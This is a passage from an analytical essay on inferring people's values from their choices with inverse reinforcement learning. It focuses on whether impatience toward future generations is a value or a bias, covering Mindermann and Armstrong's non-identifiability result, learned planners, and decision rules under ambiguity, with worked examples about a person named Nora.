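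His point is that people want many things for the sake of others. Someone who gets vaccinated probably doesn't enjoy being vaccinated. She values it because she believes it makes flu less likely. An IRL program that records only that vaccination is "rewarding" for her loses that link, and with it the inference that she would also want other ways to avoid flu. In his formula, the total value of an outcome o is

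V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, x)

Here V is the value of an outcome, not of a state as in earlier formulas, and r(o) is what the outcome is worth to her in itself. The sum runs over the further outcomes x that she thinks o will affect. Impact is the expected value of what happens to x if o occurs, minus the expected value if o doesn't occur.

Suppose Ruth would pay at most 5 units for a seawall, which she values only as protection against a flood in 150 years (own example). She believes it would cut the chance of the flood from 60 to 10 percent, so avoiding the flood must be worth 5/0.5 = 10 units to her. If she also believes that restoring a marsh would cut the chance from 60 to 30 percent, an observer can predict that she would pay up to 0.3 × 10 = 3 units for it, without having seen her make any decision about marshes. The same approach would help with the woman and her 99 boring days, because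 an observer who knows what the task is for can predict that she would drop it if the goal disappeared.

This improves on fitting a curve, but the observer needs to know Ruth's beliefs as well as her choices. If she thinks the seawall would cut the risk by only 25 percentage points, avoiding the flood is worth 20 units to her, not 10. The method also assumes that her values are connected as means and ends. De Font-Reaulx supports this assumption with evidence from neuroscience, where many studies explain motivation as a calculation of expected value. That evidence doesn't rule out that some people have never connected their views about seawalls with their views about anything else.

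The larger gap is that reasons of this kind connect means to ends, and concern for people in 2200 is usually not a means to anything nearer. Two donors might both pay for malaria nets because they want to prevent children's deaths, though one cares about any child's death, whenever it happens, and the other cares only about children alive today. They have the same reasons for buying nets and make all the same choices about the present. They differ in r for deaths in the distant future, and the formula takes r as given. De Font-Reaulx argues that an AI with a suitable model could easily infer that people want to avoid unprecedented catastrophes, because these would destroy so much that they care about. That is convincing for a catastrophe in their own lifetimes, but for one in 300 years it works only if the things they care about include how people fare then.

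An observer could ask the two donors why children's deaths matter to them. An answer that mentions no date would be some evidence for the wider concern, and the donors could check it against other cases, such as a choice between two seawalls. But this method relies on general principles, and people often state those more broadly than they apply them.

De Font-Reaulx leaves open what an AI should do when a value rests on a false belief, as with a smoker who thinks smoking is harmless. The same problem arises on a larger scale with Cropper and colleagues' respondents. If nearly a third of those who always chose the present did so because they trusted future technology, and that trust turns out to be misplaced, an AI would fund different programmes depending on whether it followed their choice or the concern behind it.

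## Is impatience one of a person's values or a failure to act on them?

Suppose an observer has solved every problem described so far and knows exactly how Nora weighs other people and the future (own example). She gives strangers alive today a weight of λ = 0.25 relative to herself. She discounts everyone's future, including her own, by a factor of γ = 0.946 per year, so people living a century from now get a weight of 0.25 × 0.946¹⁰⁰, or about 0.001.

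A system acting for Nora still has to decide whether to copy the discounting in her choices. If she values the distant future as little as her choices suggest, the system should use 0.001. If she cares about strangers equally whenever they live but gives in to impatience when she chooses, it should use 0.25. Both descriptions predict the same choices, so the system cannot learn which is right from any record of them.

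### One policy, many explanations

Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam’s razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show how general this problem is. They split a person into a reward function r and a planner p. The planner turns the reward function into a policy π, and it contains all her biases and mistakes:

p(r) = π

A planner is a behavioural model that the observer has to infer along with the rewards. The observer can place Nora's discounting in either the rewards or the planner. If it is in the rewards, each unit that people receive a century from now has a reward of 0.001, and the planner makes no mistakes. If it is in the planner, each of those units has a reward of 0.25, and the planner multiplies the value of anything t years away by 0.946^t.

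Mindermann and Armstrong assume that the observer knows the whole policy. Such an observer could have told whether the woman with 99 days of boring work enjoyed it, but only by assuming that she would drop a task she disliked once it had no purpose. Without any assumption about the planner, every reward function is compatible with every policy, because for any policy there is a planner that produces it whatever reward function it receives.

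Three extreme pairs fit Nora's behaviour perfectly:

- Her reward is 1 for whatever she actually does in each state and 0 for anything else, and she always takes the action with the highest immediate reward. On this account she is perfectly rational and wanted every result she got, including her typing errors.
- Her reward is −1 for whatever she does and 0 for anything else, and she always takes the action with the lowest reward.
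- Her reward is 0 for everything, and her planner produces her usual behaviour regardless.

For any realistic pairing of a person's values with how she pursues them, reversing both gives another pairing that fits her behaviour equally well. If Nora mildly wishes strangers well and pursues that wish imperfectly, we could describe her behaviour just as accurately by saying that she mildly wishes them harm but tends to act against that wish.

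A system that acts on the wrong pair can do great damage. A policy's regret is how far its reward falls short of the best policy's. Suppose a system's policy earns V under r, and so −V under −r. When the two regrets are added, V cancels, and the sum is the gap between the best and worst rewards that any policy could achieve under r. At least one of the regrets must therefore be at least half that gap. Mindermann and Armstrong take this result from work by Everitt and colleagues, and conclude that an observer who makes no assumptions about the planner can never rule out a regret half as large as the largest possible.

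### Preferring the simpler explanation

Scientists often choose the simplest of several competing explanations. Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object.

A short program can take any pair that fits Nora's behaviour, including the true one, and run its planner on its reward function to get π. A few more lines build the tailored reward function from π, and a few more pick the action with the highest reward. The tailored pair is therefore at most slightly more complex than the true pair or any other pair that fits. Turning a realistic pair into its negative twin takes only two minus signs.

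Mindermann and Armstrong also argue that the true pair is considerably more complex than the extreme ones, because it has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation. For example, an irrelevant number seems to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The policy alone doesn't settle such details, because judgements of what is irrational vary between cultures and between people. This second part is a conjecture that they argue for but don't prove. The first part depends on the choice of programming language, since somebody could invent one in which the true pair has the shortest description, although they would have to build the true pair into the language to do so.

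Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, objects in general to favouring a hypothesis for its simplicity, as one might favour 0.001 for Nora because it requires no bias. He knows of no serious foundation for the belief that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true. He also questions whether choosing one of several equally well-supported hypotheses leads to good decisions, and would rather consider all of them when deciding.

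Nobody who watched Nora would think she wished strangers harm. People constantly judge each other's mistakes, and they often agree. Mindermann and Armstrong infer that people must share some assumptions, beyond a preference for simple explanations, about what others want and what counts as roughly rational. They call these normative assumptions, because observation alone can't supply them.

A weak normative assumption, such as that people usually do things that serve their goals, is enough to rule out the perverse Nora. It doesn't help us choose between the two weights, since both describe a recognisable kind of person. That choice takes a more disputable assumption. Assuming that a steady pattern of choice expresses a value would give 0.001, while assuming that a tendency someone would disown on reflection is a mistake could give 0.25.

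### Narrow concern or lack of attention

The same doubt applies to λ. Nora's weight of 0.25 on living strangers might express limited concern. She might instead care about them as much as about herself, but have a planner that takes in only a quarter of what happens to them. If both her impatience and her narrow altruism could be either values or failures, her choices allow four weights on people a century away:

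| | Narrow altruism is a value | Narrow altruism is inattention |
|---|---|---|
| Impatience is a value | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Impatience is a failure | 0.25 | 1 |

Some recent methods try to measure attention. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) infers attentional biases from behaviour using a model of how people plan. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), the robot directs the person's attention to features that the first demonstrations left unclear, then asks for more demonstrations. The method assumes that the reward function stays the same between rounds and only attention to each feature changes.

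Suppose Nora's choices imply a λ of 0.25 until someone shows her photographs of the families who would benefit, and 0.6 afterwards (own example). Under the robot's assumption that her reward function is fixed, 0.6 is closer to what she valued all along. But the photographs might have made her feel watched, or moved her only while she looked at them. Her choices would be the same under any of these explanations. A fixed reward function seems a reasonable assumption for a household task, but here it is the point in dispute.

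### Learning the biases from data

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tests whether a program can learn the planner. A neural network serves as the planner, taking an environment and a reward function as inputs and producing a policy. When the rewards are known, the program can adjust the network until it reproduces a demonstrator's choices. The program can then hold the network fixed and adjust the rewards to infer what the demonstrator wanted in a new task.

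They assumed throughout that a demonstrator plans in the same way in similar environments. That alone doesn't exclude the negative twin, so each of their algorithms needs a further assumption. Algorithm 1 assumes that the observer knows what the demonstrator wants in some of the tasks. It learned the planner from 7,000 such tasks, then inferred the rewards in 1,000 others. Algorithm 2 assumes that the demonstrator is close to optimal. It first trained the network to imitate a simulated optimal agent, then adjusted the network and the rewards together to fit the demonstrator's behaviour in 8,000 tasks.

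The demonstrators were all simulated agents that moved around small grids in which seven squares had rewards or penalties. Some were naive or sophisticated hyperbolic discounters, some looked only a few steps ahead, and others were too confident or not confident enough that their moves would succeed. The test also included an optimal demonstrator and a noisy version of every type. The table shows the average share of the possible reward that a system would earn if it planned perfectly with the inferred rewards.

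| Treatment of the planner | Share of possible reward |
|---|---|
| Learned from tasks with known rewards (Algorithm 1) | 89.5% |
| Learned, starting from an optimal planner (Algorithm 2) | 86.4% |
| Assumed to be Boltzmann-rational | 79.7% |
| Assumed to be optimal | 67.0% |
| Learned together with the rewards, from no particular start | 2.6% |

The bottom row is what we would expect from Mindermann and Armstrong's theorem. But with a modest extra assumption, learning the bias worked better on average than assuming the wrong bias.

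The neural network was an imperfect planner, and this cancelled much of the gain. When the demonstrator was optimal, an exact planning method earned 98.1 percent of the possible reward, compared with 86.9 percent for Algorithm 1. The exact method also did better with noise-free hyperbolic discounters, earning 96 to 97 percent against 91 to 92, although it made no allowance for their bias. But the exact method averaged only 71.9 percent over all demonstrators. Shah and colleagues concluded that, for the foreseeable future, systems will need a compromise between learning biases freely and building in known ones.

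Hyperbolic discounting may have done little harm in this task because, as Shah and colleagues suggest, an observer who assumes optimal behaviour can still find the best square as long as the demonstrator eventually goes there. Nora won't live to see the next century, so her behaviour gives no such clue.

Neither algorithm would be neutral about whether her impatience is a value or a bias. Algorithm 2 starts from a planner that makes no mistakes, and the pair with a weight of 0.001 already fits her choices, so training would give no reason to change it. Algorithm 1 would need tasks in which the observer knows how much she really values later benefits. Her pension choices might serve if the observer declared that a unit at 80 is worth as much to her as a unit at 40, but that would amount to deciding that her impatience is a bias.

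By the time this work appeared, more than a year after Shah had done it, he was no longer very optimistic about ambitious value learning. He thought it unlikely that anyone would need to infer all human values perfectly before acting on them, and he preferred systems that start with an adequate understanding of what people want and keep learning. He still expected the impossibility result to be a problem only in theory. He may be right about tasks where people broadly agree on what counts as a mistake, but there is no such agreement on whether pure time preference is one.

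### Learners and short-sighted drivers

Later work has changed other parts of the model of the demonstrator. *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) models people who are still learning what their actions lead to. Marta and Ines planted trees equally often, but if they had started with no experience, Ines would have planted more after her first day of digging, while Marta would have waited for a harvest. In one of the paper's simulations, four reward functions differed only by potential shaping. Watching a demonstrator with settled habits gave no information about which was correct, but watching a fairly consistent one who was still learning eventually made the answer almost certain.

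The observer has to know that the person is learning. In a grid with 25 possible reward functions, an observer who wrongly assumed that the person's habits were settled gave the true reward function a probability barely above its initial 4 percent. Nora can't learn from experience how she feels about helping people in the next century, so this source of evidence is missing in her case.

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies "no-regret" learners, whose average shortfall from the best policy shrinks towards zero. It finds that, without further assumptions, an observer can infer only which action such a learner prefers in each state, not how the other actions compare. Assuming Boltzmann rationality makes it possible to estimate the rewards themselves, but this is a much stronger assumption about the learner.

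People may also neglect the future because they plan only a few steps ahead. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) analysed 47 people overtaking cars on a simulated highway and 52 others crossing a simulated street. Their method infers one reward function and a set of planners that add up rewards over different numbers of steps. A separate program then estimates which mixture of planners people use in each state. The method correctly predicted 65 percent of actions on the street and 72 percent on the highway, compared with 55 and 63 percent for a standard method. The inferred foresight also correlated with participants' self-reported anxiety and impulsive movement.

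If we applied such a model to Nora, we might conclude that she cares about people living a century from now but doesn't plan that far ahead. That conclusion would depend partly on how the model was designed. Kim and colleagues fixed γ at 0.99 and assumed a single reward function, so any remaining neglect of later events had to be explained by short foresight. Their better predictions are good evidence that planning varies from moment to moment, over horizons of a few seconds, but they don't show that a driver who ignored a distant car would have wanted to take it into account.

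### Which component should count?

In *The Economics of Welfare* (1920), Arthur Pigou blamed impatience on a defective "telescopic faculty" that makes later pleasures look smaller than they are. Frank Ramsey, in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928), called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" and blamed it on weak imagination. The best argument for their view is that the size of a benefit or harm doesn't depend on when it happens. A flood would hurt people as much in a century as it would today, so someone who cares less about the later flood has misjudged how bad it would be.

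That would favour 0.25. But Nora might picture the later flood vividly and still care less about it, in which case there is no misjudgement to correct. Giving up discounting altogether is also very demanding. It would justify losing 1 unit today to gain 0.001 units a year, provided the gain lasted more than a thousand years.

Some philosophers defend caring less about one's own distant future, because the psychological connections that Parfit emphasised weaken over the decades. This could justify Nora's low savings, but it does little to justify the weight of 0.001. She shares no memories with strangers alive today, so the lack of shared memories can't explain why strangers in the next century should count for less. She would need to appeal to some other tie that weakens over the generations, such as kinship or a common culture.

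Economists who follow Paul Samuelson's idea of revealed preference treat what people choose as what they prefer. Choices are public, and the person making them bears the consequences, whereas anyone who claims to know what Nora "really" wants has an excuse for overruling her. A system that corrects her impatience might later correct her friendships. On this view, the weight is 0.001 and no further inquiry is needed. Mindermann and Armstrong accept revealed preference as a fair approximation in many cases, but reply that people who fail to reach an achievable goal didn't necessarily want to fail. Someone who pays for a gym membership and then stays at home reveals two conflicting preferences, so somebody has to decide which one counts. But overruling Nora is harder to justify, because her choices never conflict.

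A few alignment researchers think preferences are the wrong target. Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that AI systems should instead meet standards suited to their social role, which the people affected would have to agree on. Shah has likewise become more interested in inferring norms than in copying calculations of expected value. This approach is attractive because a trustee who follows rules about what she may do with other people's money can do her job well without a theory of her client's impatience. But a rule for long-term funds still has to specify how much the people of the next century matter, and those people can't take part in the agreement.

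These arguments support a weight of 0.25 on strangers somewhat better than a weight of 0.001, because the best defence of discounting applies mainly within a single life. But Nora may care more about generations closer to her own, so 0.001 isn't ruled out, and a cautious system would have to keep both weights as possibilities.

### Averaging the two weights

Suppose the system can give up 1 unit of Nora's money so that people in a century receive x units. With a weight of 0.25, it should do so only if x is more than 4, and with a weight of 0.001, only if x is more than 1,000. Both weights lead to the same choice when x is below 4 or above 1,000, so the ambiguity is harmless in those cases. This is in line with Skalse and Abate's point that ambiguity matters only when it changes what the system does.

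If the system assigns the two weights equal probability, their average is 0.1255, and it gives whenever x is more than about 8. The higher weight accounts for 99.6 percent of that average. Even if the system assigns 0.25 a probability of only 1 percent, the average is 0.0035, and the higher weight accounts for 72 percent of it. The lower weight contributes more than half only when the probability of 0.25 is below 0.4 percent. Martin Weitzman made a similar argument about uncertain discount rates in 1998, concluding that the lowest possible rate should be used for the very distant future.

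This result depends on the unit of measurement. So far, a unit of welfare for Nora today has counted as 1 under both descriptions. If a unit for people in a century counts as 1 instead, Nora's own unit is worth either 4 or 1,000. The system then gives only if x is more than the average, 502, which comes mostly from the description that gives future people less weight. Using Nora's present welfare as the unit seems more natural, because the two descriptions disagree about the future and not about how much she enjoys her money today. But this choice is another assumption that we can't infer from her behaviour.

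The choice of prior has a similar effect. If every weight between 0.001 and 0.25 is equally likely, the average is again 0.1255. If the prior is instead uniform on the logarithm of the weight, so that the weight is as likely to lie between 0.001 and 0.002 as between 0.1 and 0.2, the average is 0.045 and the threshold is 22 units.

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, find a related bias in IRL. A common prior treats all reward functions within fixed limits as equally likely. More of those functions favour some policies than others, so the prior makes some kinds of behaviour more probable before anyone has observed anything. Lazzati and Metelli instead treat each policy that a demonstrator might show as equally likely, then plan with the average of the reward functions that fit. But their method takes the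 behavioural model as given, so it averages over the rewards that fit one planner, while Nora's two weights come from two different planners.

### Acting on what both weights support

A system could instead give only when both weights favour it. It would then wait until x was more than 1,000, exactly as if 0.001 were correct. Whether this kind of caution works for or against giving depends on the starting point. If Nora already paid 1 unit a year into a seawall fund, a system that changed things only when both weights agreed would cancel the payment only if the benefit fell below 4 units.

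Minimax regret treats giving and keeping alike. It chooses the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. At x = 100, giving has a regret of 0.9 if the true weight is 0.001, while keeping the money has a regret of 24 if the true weight is 0.25. The system therefore gives. In general it gives when

1 − 0.001x < 0.25x − 1

which again means that x is more than about 8. The match with the even average is no accident. *Orthogonal Policy Learning with Ordinal Outcomes* (2026) finds, for decisions about whom to treat, that the minimax-regret policy depends on the midpoint of the range that the data allow.

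| Rule | Benefit needed to give up 1 unit |
|---|---|
| Use 0.25 | 4 |
| Average, even odds | 8 |
| Minimax regret | 8 |
| Average, 1 percent chance of 0.25 | 287 |
| Use 0.001 | 1,000 |
| Give only if both weights agree | 1,000 |

Lazzati and Metelli (2025) also use midpoints in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. They object that most existing methods pick an arbitrary reward function from those that fit and treat it as the truth. Their algorithm finds the largest and smallest values of the quantity of interest across all the reward functions that fit. It reports the midpoint and the largest possible error, which is half the gap between the two values. For Nora's weight, it would report 0.1255, with an error of at most 0.1245.

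In Lazzati and Metelli's illustration, a simulated woman named Alice prefers one route along a road to another by 0.39. After six pieces of information about her preferences, the possible values still range from −0.62 to 1.02. The algorithm estimates 0.20, which could be wrong by up to 0.82. An arbitrary choice of reward function could have been wrong by twice as much. But the range includes zero, so from this information alone, Alice might prefer the other route. A system that acted on 0.20 without checking the error would not account for this. Lazzati and Metelli use the size of the error to decide when a system needs more information.

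Low regret in one decision also doesn't guarantee low regret in others. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) points out that guarantees for a fixed set of options generally don't hold for a different set, whereas an accurate estimate of the person's utility function does. If x is 2,000, the system can act for Nora with no regret while learning nothing new about her values, and it will be just as uncertain when the next offer is worth 100.

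### Asking a question that separates them

The system has to ask Nora about the discounting itself, because both descriptions predict the same answer to another choice between money now and benefits later. It could tell her that her choices treat one stranger today as equal to about 250 strangers in a century, and ask whether she wants it to follow that ratio with her money. If she says yes, it uses 0.001. If she is surprised and says that the date shouldn't matter, it uses 0.25.

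A reliable answer could be worth a lot to Nora. Suppose the system manages 1,000 units, each of which would provide 100 units in a century, and considers the weights 0.001 and 0.25 equally likely. If it has to guess, it gives everything away. A reliable answer would spare Nora a loss of 900 units if 0.001 is correct and change nothing if 0.25 is, so it is worth 450 units on average.

But her answer is also behaviour, and it comes from the same planner as her other choices. She might say that the date doesn't matter because that answer sounds more generous. To give her answer more weight than her choices, the system must assume that people are more reliable when they reflect. Mindermann and Armstrong warn that people's judgements of their own values can change with something as trivial as the order of the questions, and Frederick's respondents valued future lives very differently depending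 on how he asked.

The system can reduce this problem by asking in several ways and on different days. It could show Nora how it would use her money under each weight, or ask what she would want a trustee to do for someone else in her position. If her answers agree, they are reasonable grounds for choosing a weight. If they don't, the system can still act for her when a gift would provide fewer than 4 units or more than 1,000, and leave the decisions in between to her.
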